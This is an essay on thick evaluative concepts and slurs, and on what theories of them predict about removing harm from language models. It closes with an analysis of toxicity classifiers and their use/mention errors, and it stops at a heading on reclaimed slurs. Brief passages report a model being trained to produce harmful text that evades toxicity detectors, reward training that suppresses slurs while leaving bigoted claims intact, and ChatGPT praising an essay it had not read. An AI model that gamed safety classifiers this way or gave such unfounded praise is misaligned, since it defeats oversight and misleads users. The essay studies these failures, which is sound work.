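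Kirchin illustrates the idea with chocolate. Refusing to share it with a small child who desperately wants some may be cruel, but it may be kind if it protects her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing may be kinder, even if it harms her teeth. Giving extra chocolate to her alone may be unfair to the other children but still kind, if nothing else will stop her crying. An outsider could add a clause to a definition of kindness for each case, but another circumstance could always reverse the verdict. Kirchin calls this "outrunning", because the concept goes beyond any description of the cases so far.

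If the argument works, "rude" can't mean "bad because it causes offence by indicating a lack of respect", and "cruel" can't mean "bad" plus some description of suffering. Moral philosophers who discuss only what is good or right would then be leaving out part of their subject. However, Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, points out that McDowell did not mention a distinction between thick and thin. McDowell's targets were Hare and J. L. Mackie, who both thought people project values onto a world that contains none, and his remarks about shapelessness apply to "good" as much as to "cruel".

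### Two parts, neither of which is enough

The argument assumes that any descriptive part of a thick concept must settle on its own what the concept applies to. Separabilists can reject this. "Good knife" has a descriptive part and an evaluative part, but someone who knows only which things are knives can't predict which ones a cook will call good. The outsider may fail with "lewd" for the same reason, because she lacks the evaluative part and both parts help determine which dances are lewd.

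Hare's version of separabilism is vulnerable to McDowell's argument. On this version, an act is tactful if it has certain non-evaluative features, T, and is good because it has them. Hare also held that anyone who judges one thing good because it is T must judge everything else that is T to be good. So all and only tactful acts are T, and an outsider could learn to recognize T.

Simon Blackburn avoids this result by making the attitude depend on the case. He imagines people who say "fat" with a sneer. They might withhold the sneer from Luciano Pavarotti, however fat he was, because he was "so transcendentally uncontemptible in other ways". So the sneering word does not apply to every fat person, even though its descriptive part is just "fat" and the attitude lies only in the tone of voice. Roberts adds that this works only if no set of rules captures the exceptions. If the exceptions were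 "great tenors and close relatives", an outsider could add them to the description and predict the sneer perfectly.

Stephan Burton made a similar proposal about thick words, in which "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". Taking a benefit for yourself may not be selfish if two other people could each have had an equal one instead, but it might be if seven people lost out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of what determines which circumstances count, and whether anyone could identify them without already understanding "selfish". If nobody could, Burton hasn't explained the word in simpler terms, though he may still be right that it has two parts.

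### Elstein and Hurka's formulas

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed two more detailed patterns in 2009. In the first, the meaning of a thick word specifies the general kind of feature that makes a thing good, but not which features of that kind do so. Their example is distributive justice:

To call a distribution just means that it is good and that it has certain properties, concerning how it distributes things, that make any distribution with those properties good.

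The meaning of "just" does not specify which properties make a distribution good. One person may think equality does and another may think rewarding effort does, though both understand the word. An outsider who knows only that justice concerns distributions can't tell which distributions the insiders will call just.

The second pattern, for virtues and vices, places a further evaluation inside the description. Rearranged slightly, the analysis of courage is:

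To say that an act is courageous means that the act is good, that the agent accepts harm or a risk of harm for the sake of goods that outweigh it, and that accepting harm or risk in this way makes any act good.

Suppose Ana runs into a burning house to save a child, and Ben runs into the house next door to save his hat. Both risk the same burns. A child's life outweighs that risk and a hat doesn't, so condition (b) is true of Ana but not of Ben. To reach this verdict, we have to judge what children and hats are worth. An outsider who didn't know how the insiders valued them would have to guess whom the insiders would call courageous. They might call Ben courageous too if the hat were a sacred relic. Conditions (a) and (c) add the praise. The only evaluative words in the formula are "good", "goods" and "harm", so it explains a thick concept in terms of thin ones, but it doesn't give the outsider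 a way to predict how insiders will use the concept.

The formula for courage seems too strict, because many people would call a soldier courageous even if his cause was bad. But Elstein and Hurka offer their analyses only as sketches, and a better one could keep the same structure. Brent Kyle's alternative, on which "courageous" means something like "true to a good cause despite risk", seems too loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many reckless acts would satisfy it.

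Kirchin complains that Elstein and Hurka "sneakily" use just three letters to stand for the properties that make distributions good. If no description can fully capture kindness, then three properties won't be enough, and neither will any other finite number. But a separabilist can accept this. Roberts analyses "tactful" so that a tactful act has some properties connected with other people's feelings and is good because of them, although these properties have nothing non-evaluative in common from one act to the next. Tact is then shapeless but still has a descriptive part and an evaluative part. So even if McDowell is right about shapelessness, inseparability doesn't follow.

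### How anyone learns the word

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue directly against shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. A child who has heard adults call a few dozen acts cruel can recognise cruelty in an act unlike any of them, and other people will usually agree with her. This ability would be a mystery if the acts she learned from had nothing in common, so they conclude that there must be a pattern which competent speakers track. Roberts notes that this debate has mostly concerned thin concepts, but the argument applies at least as well to thick ones.

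McDowell's defenders can reply that the acts have their cruelty in common, and that the child learns to see it by coming to share the adults' concerns. Children probably do learn this way. But the child still has to respond to something she can see or hear, such as a boy crying while others laugh. Supervenience implies that the cruelty can't vary unless facts of this kind vary too, and it is hard to see how her judgements could be so reliable if those facts formed no pattern.

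The pattern may exist even if nobody can state it. People recognise a friend's face without being able to describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. If cruelty is like this, an outsider could in principle learn to predict the insiders' judgements without sharing their outlook, but it would be extremely difficult in practice. This difficulty is enough to make premise 3 seem obvious, so the outsider's likely failure is poor evidence that no pattern exists. A language model that applied "cruel" correctly to new cases would not settle the matter either, because it would have learned from text full of the insiders' judgements.

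### Irreducible thickness

Since shapelessness is compatible with separability, Roberts asks what else an inseparabilist has to believe. She offers three conditions for a concept such as tact:

- An act is tactful because of features of a certain sort, which we may be able to describe roughly, but there is no non-evaluative shape to the tactful acts.
- Those features make the act tactful, as opposed to making it good in some way that "tactful" then reports.
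- Which features do this in a given case is something that only an evaluation of that case can determine.

Her examples support the first and third conditions. Slipping out of a conversation unnoticed can be tactful, and so can staying and drawing attention to oneself. Even interrupting someone rudely can be tactful if he is about to make an embarrassing blunder. The second condition distinguishes Roberts's inseparabilist from every separabilist discussed so far. On this view, calling an act tactful already evaluates it, and the speaker need not also think that it is good.

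If a connection with "good" doesn't make "tactful" evaluative, something else must. Jonathan Dancy suggests that thick and thin concepts both matter to action in their own right. The fact that something is water gives you a reason to act only given some further fact, such as that you are thirsty, whereas nobody needs a further fact to explain why it matters that an act is courageous. But some philosophers, including Williams, hold that all reasons depend on what the agent cares about. On their view, courage also matters only given a further fact about the agent. "Chaste" is another problem for Dancy's suggestion, since many people deny that chastity matters at all.

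Kirchin is an inseparabilist, but he concedes that the argument from shapelessness "does not quite work" and relies instead on an account of what evaluation is. He thinks that "macabre" and "grotesque" are evaluative even when a speaker uses them with neither approval nor disapproval, whereas most philosophers assume that to evaluate something is to be for it or against it. On his account, thick concepts are as purely evaluative as thin ones, only more specific, and contain no neutral description to extract. This fits the way critics talk about films and paintings. But it makes the boundary of the evaluative very unclear, and Kirchin allows that even "similar" and "relevant" might be evaluative.

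Blackburn has a practical objection to inseparability. He thinks that men who call adult women "cute" are responding with admiration or desire to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. To criticise them, he argues, we have to distinguish the appearance from the response and say that the appearance doesn't merit it. But an inseparabilist can make nearly the same criticism. Even if "cute" has no separate parts, it can still entail something about a person's appearance, and we can deny that such an appearance is admirable in an adult.

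Williams thought that people who question a traditional way of life may lose its thick concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they might instead keep the concepts without the attitudes. This seems right for at least some words. A woman who grew up in a strict religious community and left it can usually still tell which clothes her parents would call immodest, though she no longer sees anything wrong with them. But she was once an insider, so her case doesn't show that she could have learned the word without the attitude.

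### Judgement as background

If a thick word can lose its attitude and still apply to the same things, the attitude may never have been part of its meaning. Hare and Blackburn both saw evidence for this in the fact that thick words can both praise and criticise. "Tidy" is normally a compliment, but "too tidy" is a criticism, and someone might complain that this year's carnival was not lewd enough. Väyrynen (2011), in *Thick Concepts and Variability*, shows that these examples prove little, because "too" and "enough" compare a thing with some standard. "Michael is too industrious to have time for his friends" criticises Michael for exceeding a standard, and "industrious" can still be a word of praise.

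Väyrynen thinks the judgement is pragmatic, but he relies on different evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. People who reject traditional sexual morality are reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste". They are also reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste", "Is Isolde chaste?" or "If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan", though none of these attributes chastity to her. So the approval remains in negations, questions and conditionals, much as the contempt in a slur does. Speakers can also set the approval aside. "Whether or not Isolde is chaste, her sexual restraint is no credit to her" sounds coherent, which would be hard to explain if being chaste entailed being good in some way.

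On Väyrynen's account, speakers who use a thick word normally take the judgement for granted and are mainly making some other point. Hearers recognise the judgement because they know that most people who call things lewd disapprove of them. This is close to Bolinger's account of why slurs offend. If Väyrynen is right, description and judgement can be separated fairly easily, and "lewd" could still apply to the same dances after everyone had stopped disapproving of them.

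Kyle defends the opposing view, that the judgement is part of a thick word's truth conditions. He points out that "He isn't happy" tends to suggest that he is unhappy, and thinks "Isolde isn't chaste" similarly suggests that she is unchaste, which the objector does not want to imply. "Isolde might be chaste" suggests that somebody could be chaste, which the objector would deny if chastity entails goodness. These explanations are plausible, but Kyle needs a different one for each sentence, and neither explains why the remark about Isolde's restraint sounds coherent. Matti Eklund raises a more worrying problem for Väyrynen. If people could object to "good" in the way they object to "chaste", the same evidence would suggest that even "good" is not evaluative in meaning.

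### Experiments on taking the judgement back

In *Separability and the Effect of Valence* (2020), Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter tested whether speakers can use a thick word and then cancel the judgement. They asked 205 people to read statements such as "Amy's behaviour was rude, but I'm not saying anything negative about it" and rate whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes"). Statements that cancelled a conversational suggestion averaged 3.74, and those that cancelled something the sentence entails averaged 7.17. Statements that cancelled the judgement in a negative thick word also averaged 7.17, but those with positive thick words averaged only 5.81, a difference no theory had predicted.

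The follow-up, Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, had 779 participants, six positive words and six negative ones. Some participants read about a person's behaviour and others about a person's character. Each person saw only one type of sentence:

| What the speaker cancelled | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| A suggestion that depends on context | This chocolate is good value, but I'm not saying we should buy it | 2.70 |
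| A suggestion that arises in most contexts | Zoe ate some of the cookies, but I'm not saying she left any | 3.04 |
| Praise of behaviour | Amy's behaviour was friendly, but I'm not saying anything positive about it | 5.98 |
| Praise of character | Amy is friendly, but I'm not saying anything positive about her | 6.22 |
| Criticism of character | Amy is rude, but I'm not saying anything negative about her | 7.21 |
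| Criticism of behaviour | Amy's behaviour was rude, but I'm not saying anything negative about it | 7.29 |
| Something the sentence entails | This is a couch, but I'm not saying it's a piece of furniture | 7.33 |

Every negative word scored higher than its positive opposite. "Cruel" had the highest score of all the thick words, 8.05 for behaviour, and "honest" had the lowest, 5.12. Participants found it more contradictory to call behaviour cruel without criticising it than to call something a lake without saying that it is made of water (the lake statement scored 6.10).

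These results are strong evidence that the judgement in a thick word is not an ordinary conversational suggestion. They don't show that it is part of the truth conditions, because presuppositions and conventional implicatures are also hard to cancel, as Willemsen and Reuter acknowledge. They don't refute Väyrynen either, because the participants read blunt denials, which sound odd on his account too, whereas his best examples set the judgement aside indirectly, with phrases like "whether or not".

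The difference between positive and negative words is harder to interpret. In 2020 Willemsen and Reuter tested three explanations. One was that the negative words were stronger, but another group of participants rated the positive words as more intense. Another was that people might find it easier to imagine courage that is bad than cruelty that is good. To test this, they asked how natural it sounded to say "What Tom did was courageous, but good" or "What Tom did was rude, but bad". The positive versions still sounded more natural, 3.81 against 2.71. The researchers reasoned that such sentences don't prompt people to look for exceptions, so the result counted against the explanation. But "courageous, but good" makes sense only to someone who has thought of courage that isn't good. In 2021 they called the explanation "very powerful" and reported that participants had spent longer on positive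 words, 7.5 seconds against 6.6 in sentences about behaviour, as they might if they were thinking of exceptions.

In 2020 they preferred to explain the difference by social norms, because unintended criticism does more harm than unintended praise. Participants agreed more strongly that a speaker who means nothing negative shouldn't use a negative word (6.9) than that a speaker who means nothing positive shouldn't use a positive one (5.8). This result doesn't distinguish a social norm from a fact about meaning, because if "cruel" means something bad, people who mean nothing bad shouldn't say it anyway.

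Later work makes it unlikely that the difference has much to do with thickness. *The polarity effect of evaluative language* (Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter, 2022) found the same asymmetry between "good" and "bad". Hardly anyone thinks that "good" is a neutral description with praise added by context, so the lower scores for "honest" and "friendly" are weak evidence that their praise can be separated from their meaning. *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* (Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) argues that people use positive words in two ways in ordinary conversation. That is plausible, since "The receptionist was friendly" can be warm praise or little more than a report that nothing went wrong.

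The same group has also looked for evaluation in ordinary usage. Dictionaries that score words for positive or negative feeling can't identify it, since one of them gives "honest" and "sunny" the same score, although only "honest" expresses approval. In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023) counted how often "truly" and "really" came before 45 adjectives in a large collection of American English. "Truly" preceded "honest" 1.34 times per thousand uses and "sunny" 0.17 times. After two extreme cases were left out, a statistical model using both counts correctly sorted 39 of 43 adjectives into evaluative and non-evaluative. It misclassified "cruel" as non-evaluative, although the judgement in "cruel" was the hardest to cancel, so the two methods evidently measure different things. The counts show how often people emphasise a judgement, which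 may have little to do with how closely it is tied to the word.

### How thick terms differ from slurs

Thick terms most resemble slurs when people reject the values behind them. Someone who objects to "lewd" avoids it even in questions and conditionals, as a decent person avoids "Boche". Bianca Cepollaro and Isidora Stojanovic argue that both kinds of word presuppose a value judgment, which therefore remains in questions and conditionals. On their view, "cruel" works the same way, but the judgment goes unnoticed because nearly everyone already agrees that cruelty is bad.

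One difference between slurs and thick terms is how we determine what they apply to. Camp's bet about whether a firm will hire a "Boche" depends only on whether it hires a German. A bet that the new manager will be cruel is much harder to settle without making a value judgement. If she publicly criticises a lazy employee, the two sides may agree about everything she said and still disagree about who won. We should expect this if evaluation helps determine which acts are cruel, as McDowell, Blackburn, and Elstein and Hurka all believe in different ways.

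Slurs can also offend when a speaker only mentions them, but thick terms don't. "'Rude' has four letters" upsets nobody, so explanations of offensiveness based on taboo or sound don't apply to thick terms. Nobody deserves contempt for being German, but cruel people usually do deserve criticism for what they have done. An editor can therefore remove the contempt from "Lessing was Boche" without losing anything true about Lessing, while removing the criticism from "The guards were cruel" may well lose something true about the guards.

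The editor could instead describe what happened, for example that the guards laughed while a prisoner begged for water. Shapelessness doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out a single description that fits all cruel acts. But the editor needs to know what the guards did, which the original sentence doesn't specify, and most readers of the new sentence will conclude that the guards were cruel.

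## What each view predicts about removing harm from a language model

Philosophers developed their theories of slurs and thick concepts for human speakers. Applying these theories to a language model requires extra assumptions about what the model's sentences mean and what its internal vectors represent. Most of the predictions below are therefore extrapolations that the theories' defenders have not made and might in some cases reject.

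### Whether a model's sentences mean anything

Suppose a chatbot outputs "Lessing was Boche". If this is a meaningless string of characters, it doesn't mean that Lessing was German, and it makes no sense to talk about removing the contempt and keeping the rest.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that chatbots' outputs have no meaning. In one example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees the animal, but it is a piece of sports equipment. They expect most people to judge that she said something false, and conclude that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They argue that every word's meaning depends on intentions in some such way, and that models trained only on text can't form the right ones. On their view, readers supply an "ersatz" meaning, as they might if an ant crawling across sand left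 a trail that looked like an English sentence.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: chatbots' outputs are meaningful, meaningful output requires an intention to communicate, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the outputs are meaningful. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that ChatGPT has intentions. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires intentions, even in human speech, so they think ordinary theories of language already apply to chatbots.

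Stone and Stojnić's best evidence comes from slips of the tongue. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae might say "rats" instead. Her sentence is still meaningful, and false, although she never intended to use the word "rats". Stone and Stojnić conclude that which word a speaker has used depends on which entry in the speaker's mental vocabulary produced it, and on that entry's history. English has two words spelled "racket". The one for sports equipment goes back to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the one for noise imitates a sound. Training gives a model different vectors for "racket" near "tennis" and near "din", and these vectors affect what the model outputs. So the model also selects one word or the other, and the word has its ordinary meaning, just as a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

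The slip is weaker evidence than Stone and Stojnić need, because the contestant was at least trying to speak English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that this general intention gave "rats" its meaning. Stone and Stojnić must therefore rely on the comparison with chess, which is fairly convincing. Their account can also explain the bat in the window, since Sita's belief about an animal would lead her to select the word for the animal. Grindrod (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, arguing that words can get their meaning from an existing language even if the system producing them has no thoughts.

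Stone and Stojnić distinguish between a sentence having a meaning and a speaker meaning it. A chatbot's sentence could therefore be contemptuous even if the chatbot feels no contempt. In a similar case they discuss, the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT a link to one of her essays in 2025, and it called the essay "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. The praise was misleading because "stunning" kept its evaluative meaning even though ChatGPT had not evaluated the essay. It is less clear whether a chatbot can derogate anyone, since derogation is an act, but the predictions below require only that its sentences have meanings.

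Many of the predictions still apply even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, because people wrote most of the documents that developers filter and many of the texts that rewriting systems edit. But predictions about a model's own output would have to refer to the contempt that readers attribute to it.

### What a model's vectors record

The other assumption is that a model's vectors reflect how people use words. If people who write "Boche" mostly write about invasion and brutality, while people who write "German" also write about opera and engineering, training will tend to give the two words different vectors. No theory of slurs entails this, and the difference doesn't favour any of them. Hom could attribute it to a claim about Germans, Potts to a feeling, and a prohibitionist to a taboo, since a taboo also affects where a word appears.

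Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a vector represents a feature only if it reliably carries information about that feature and the model uses the information. Detecting contempt in a model's vectors is therefore not enough to show that they represent it. Researchers test for representation of grammatical number by training a simple classifier to tell from the vectors whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They then erase that information and check whether the model gets worse at choosing between "is" and "are". For contempt, they would erase whatever distinguishes contemptuous sentences about Germans from neutral ones and check whether the model's continuations become less contemptuous.

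### The predictions

In the table, "works" introduces what the view predicts an intervention will achieve, "loses" introduces what it predicts will be lost, and "against" introduces a result that would count against the view. The column for word filters covers filters applied to training data as well as to output.

| View | Word filter | Rewriting | Steering | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
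| Contempt is part of a slur's truth conditions | Works: blocks a false claim about people. Loses: true denials, such as "There are no Boches". Against: readers find the same claim in plain words much less derogatory. | Works: deleting the claim as well as the word. Loses: the original truth conditions, if "German" replaces "Boche". Against: readers judge that this swap never makes a true sentence false or a false one true. | Works: steering away from the claim reduces slurs too. Loses: some ability to report what bigots believe. Against: the model stops making the claim but uses slurs as often as before. | Works: teaching the model that the claim is false. Loses: little. Against: the model rejects the claim in any wording but still calls people "Boche" in factual answers. |
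| Contempt is a second layer of meaning | Works: removes contempt even after "if". Loses: facts, such as how many people are in a burning building. Against: readers find no contempt in the blocked conditionals. | Works: "German" for "Boche" in most sentences. Loses: evidence of the speaker's attitude. Against: people settle bets on the two versions differently. | Works: lowering contempt while keeping nationality. Loses: little, if developers correct for entanglement. Against: no method changes one without the other. | Works: teaching the model to choose "German". Loses: no facts, though contempt may remain in polite wording. Against: however developers train contempt away, the model forgets who is German. |
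| The sting comes from word choice, taboo or form | Works: removes the whole sting. Loses: quotations and harmless lookalikes. Against taboo and form: readers find abuse far worse than condemnation that repeats the same slur. | Works: a synonym, with no change in meaning. Loses: only associations. Against: the synonym is just as contemptuous, though it has no taboo or history of its own. | Works: making certain words less likely. Loses: nothing the model records about the group. Against taboo and form: a direction found with familiar slurs also picks out the coded use of "Monday". | Works: penalising words, whatever they mean. Loses: the ability to quote or explain them. Against taboo and form: the penalty also suppresses invented slurs that have no taboo or familiar sound. |
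| Thick concepts are inseparable | Works: removes the judgement, but only along with the description. Loses: true reports of wrongdoing. Against: a model trained without evaluative language learns which acts are cruel. | Works: describing each act in detail. Loses: the judgement and the general word. Against: one neutral phrase can replace "cruel" everywhere and fits the same acts. | Works: reducing praise and blame. Loses: accuracy about which acts are cruel. Against: the model sorts new acts just as well without any evaluation. | Works: making the model withhold verdicts. Loses: accuracy, if the evaluation itself goes. Against: a model with no trace of disapproval still applies "cruel" as people do. |
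| Thick concepts are separable | Works: removes the judgement, but the description goes with it. Loses: true reports of wrongdoing. Against Hare's version: a model trained without evaluative language can't learn which acts are cruel. | Works: "put himself first" for "was selfish". Loses: the criticism, and often some precision. Against: no neutral phrase, however broad, fits every selfish act. | Works: lowering the judgement and keeping a broad description. Loses: accuracy in hard cases, on many versions. Against: the broad description always disappears too. | Works: teaching the model to use "lewd" without disapproval. Loses: a criticism that some readers want. Against Väyrynen's version: the model can't then tell which dances people call lewd. |

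If a theorist accepts several sources of offence, as Jeshion does, one failed prediction doesn't necessarily refute their view, because another source might explain the result. But that explanation counts as a prediction only if the theorist names the source before seeing the result.

### How the less obvious predictions follow

If "Lessing was Boche" makes a false claim, a model that has learned that the claim is false should treat "Boche" like "phlogiston". It could explain the word and deny that it applies to anything, but it shouldn't call anyone Boche when answering a factual question. The test has to use factual questions because a model continuing a soldier's letter from 1916 may write "Boche" because the soldier would have. That wouldn't count against Hom or Neufeld.

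Two-layer theories are about the meanings of words, so they don't establish that steering a model's vectors will remove contempt and leave the rest of the meaning intact, though they seem to imply it. Suppose a sentence's vector has a strength of 2 along the direction *u* for "German", and the direction *v* for contempt overlaps with *u*, so that *v*·*u* = 0.3. Steering with α = −4 changes the strength for "German" by −4 × 0.3 = −1.2, leaving 0.8. The two directions could overlap even if contempt and nationality were completely separate in the meaning of "Boche", perhaps because much of the contemptuous text in the training data was about Germans.

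A developer can correct for the overlap by steering along *v* − (*v*·*u*)*u* instead, where *u* has length 1. This direction is at right angles to *u*, so the strength for "German" stays at 2. If steering along it still reduces contempt, that is some evidence for two layers. Camp's version gives less reason to expect a reduction, because a single direction may not capture a whole perspective.

Some research on language models already assumes a two-layer theory. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), for example, starts from the view that slurs both classify people and express a perspective on them. This is a sensible starting point, but if annotators label data on that assumption, a classifier trained on their labels can't provide independent evidence for it.

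Theories based on taboo or form make the strongest prediction about filters, which is that removing the word removes the offence without any loss of meaning. They also predict that a sentence condemning a slur will offend if it repeats the slur. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) contains suitable pairs of abusive and condemning sentences in mixed Hindi and English. Even the best classifier failed on roughly one pair in five, but readers' ratings of such pairs, with the slurs left visible, would test the theories more directly. If readers found the abuse far worse than the condemnation, the word's form could not explain the difference.

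Preference training could do what these theories recommend and nothing more. Stone and Stojnić point out that a reward model might simply favour certain words, whatever they mean in context. A model trained this way might avoid every known slur and still describe Germans as naturally brutal. Stojnić and Lepore could accept this, because their theory is about why slurs offend, not about everything that is wrong with bigoted writing.

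Developers could also build something like McDowell's outsider by removing evaluative language from a model's training data. They could then show the model neutral descriptions of acts and attach a made-up label to the ones that people call cruel. If the model then labeled new acts correctly, it would apparently have learned what "cruel" applies to from non-evaluative similarities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shapelessness is false if anyone can master an evaluative word in that way.

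Defenders of shapelessness deny only that cruel acts share a real similarity that one can understand without evaluation. They could reply that a pattern spread over thousands of numbers doesn't qualify. Removing all evaluation from the data would also be extremely hard, since writers' values affect which details they mention.

If the model failed, that would be even weaker evidence for inseparability. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that factors that aren't specific to evaluation can explain why neutral descriptions don't capture evaluative words. One possible factor is context. Whether someone counts as generous may depend on whether the conversation is about money, time or emotional support. But "tall" also depends on context, and it isn't evaluative. A 130-centimetre boy is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being.

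Steering may not distinguish the two views of thick concepts either. Suppose developers steer a model away from approval and disapproval, and it gets worse at telling which acts are selfish. Inseparabilists would expect this, and so would Burton, who is a separabilist. On his analysis, taking the badness out of "selfish" leaves only "putting oneself first", which also covers eating lunch before answering a friend's message. The result would count against Hare, who thinks a neutral description fits exactly the same acts, and against Väyrynen, who thinks the judgement is only in the background, but not against separability in general.

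### Two ways to misread a result

Developers can compute a direction for almost any contrast between two sets of texts, so finding one for evaluation wouldn't show that "cruel" has a separate evaluative part. A slider in a photo-editing program can turn a scarlet coat grey without changing its shape, but it doesn't follow that the concept "scarlet" consists of "coloured" plus something that isn't a colour. Thick concepts could be similar. Inseparabilists agree that cruel acts are bad and kind acts are good, so they should expect a model trained on human writing to have some direction along which the two differ. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, found that adding one direction shifted moral, other normative and descriptive judgements alike in all 14 models they tested. That result is equally compatible with Kirchin's view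 and with Elstein and Hurka's.

Failed interventions can also mislead. If steering away from contempt made a model confuse Germans with Austrians, the developers might have chosen the wrong layer, too large an α or badly matched examples. Or they might not have found a direction for contempt at all. Liga and colleagues found that most of the "moral" features they located responded to the cue word "morally". Millière and Buckner describe an earlier case in which standard models failed almost completely at tests that required grammatical structures absent from their training data, such as more deeply nested phrases. Researchers took this for a basic limitation until later work traced much of the trouble to accidental features of the tests. The models improved significantly once researchers removed those features.

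Developers could guard against this by trying the same method on an easier case, such as removing the irritation from "That damn dog is barking", where the feeling is plainly separate from the fact. If the method failed there too, its failure with "Boche" would be no evidence about slurs. But if it worked on "damn" and many similar words, and kept failing on "Boche" no matter which model layer, strength and examples the developers chose, that would be strong evidence against two-layer theories.

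## Toxicity scores on quoted, reclaimed and coded language

Developers who filter, rewrite, steer or retrain often identify offensive texts with a toxicity classifier, a program that gives a text a score between 0 and 1. If the score depends on which words a text contains rather than on whether it expresses contempt, every method that relies on the score inherits the error.

### From ratings to scores

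To build a classifier, developers collect online comments, often by searching for words that are common in abuse, and ask people to rate them. They typically ask whether the text contains rude, hateful or disrespectful language, according to *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). If seven out of ten raters say yes, the developers can set a target of *y* = 0.7. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce −[*y* ln *s* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *s*)], where *s* is the classifier's score. For a single comment, this is smallest when *s* = *y*. Over many thousands of comments, the classifier learns to rely on whatever features of the text best predict the ratings. If most of the comments containing "Boche" are abusive, the word alone is a good predictor, and the classifier may give a high score to any sentence that contains it.

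The best-known classifier is Google's Perspective. Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024), in *Recourse for Reclamation*, quote its definition of toxicity as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Because this defines offence rather than derogation, a high score for a sentence that condemns a slur while repeating it isn't necessarily a mistake by Perspective's own standard. The sentence might really drive someone away. Chien and colleagues also stress that the score measures the probability that a text is toxic. A text that scores 0.9 need not be more offensive than one that scores 0.6.

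Suppose a classifier gives a toxicity score *s* of 0.8 to "It is disgraceful to call Lessing a Boche" and 0.2 to "Germans are cruel by nature". A filter that blocks everything above 0.5 will remove the sentence condemning the slur and allow the prejudiced one. If developers train a language model with the reward 1 − *s*, the prejudiced sentence will get four times the reward of the condemnation. If they then evaluate the model with the same classifier, it will appear to have improved. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes researchers who exploited this weakness by rewarding a model for harmful text that existing detectors classed as non-toxic.

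Google is withdrawing Perspective. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), platforms are turning to language models that apply a written policy to each post. In principle, these models can take the whole sentence into account.

### Condemning abuse by repeating it

Gligorić and colleagues tested classifiers on hateful statements paired with expert-written replies. The replies often repeat a few of the original words. For example, one reply to the claim that Jews are born greedy traces that claim to medieval stereotypes. A good classifier would flag the claim but not the reply.

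| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged as hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen classifier | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

These systems are old now, but their errors are still informative. Perspective flagged a fifth of the replies and missed more than a third of the hateful statements, so changing its threshold would have reduced one error only by increasing the other.

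GPT-4 made more mistakes about the replies when the researchers asked it directly whether a text used hateful language or only mentioned it. It mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies but flagged only 9% as hateful, so it must often have left a reply unflagged without recognising that the reply was mentioning someone else's words. For hate speech and misinformation combined, it wrongly flagged 16% of the replies in which it mistook mention for use and 5% of the others. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that mistaking mention for use leads to wrong flags, but a confusing reply could cause both errors.

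Their experiment with prompts is better evidence. When they explained the distinction to GPT-4, gave it examples and asked it to reason step by step, the share of replies it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. The model could evidently tell most condemnations from abuse once the prompt made clear that the difference mattered.

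GPT-4 made more errors on some topics than others, wrongly flagging 12% of the replies defending Jews but only 1% of those defending women. It also wrongly flagged 25% of replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks, against 10% of those without. Italian participants in the experiments by Cepollaro and colleagues, by contrast, found slurs less offensive in direct quotation. But the quotation marks may not have caused GPT-4's higher error rate, because people who quote word for word may be quoting harsher language.

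*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* replaces the offensive word with a placeholder. It tests classifiers on 72 pairs of sentences in mixed Hindi and English, such as "She was called [slur]" and "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong". A classifier gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly. The best of five simple classifiers trained for the test labelled about 93% of the sentences correctly but only 82% of the pairs. It passed all 72 condemnations but missed 14 of the abusive sentences, so its errors were the opposite of censoring counterspeech. But when the researchers trained simple classifiers on a wider set of 416 sentences, many of which had no slur, the best one wrongly flagged about a third of the condemnations. The direction of the errors depends on the training data as well as on the sentences.

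Current systems can do better than these results. A frontier language model labelled all 416 sentences correctly, although it had also helped to write them, so its perfect score is optimistic. The labels are also debatable. "She was called [slur]" counts as abuse in this test, but it could just as easily be a sympathetic report of abuse. The language model marked two templates as borderline because they reported a slur without condemning it.

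An earlier collection of comments in the same language shows how misleading a high score can be. Its compilers replaced slurs with placeholders, but only in certain kinds of comments. A rule that flagged every comment with a placeholder, and ignored everything else, was right every time.

### Reclaimed slurs

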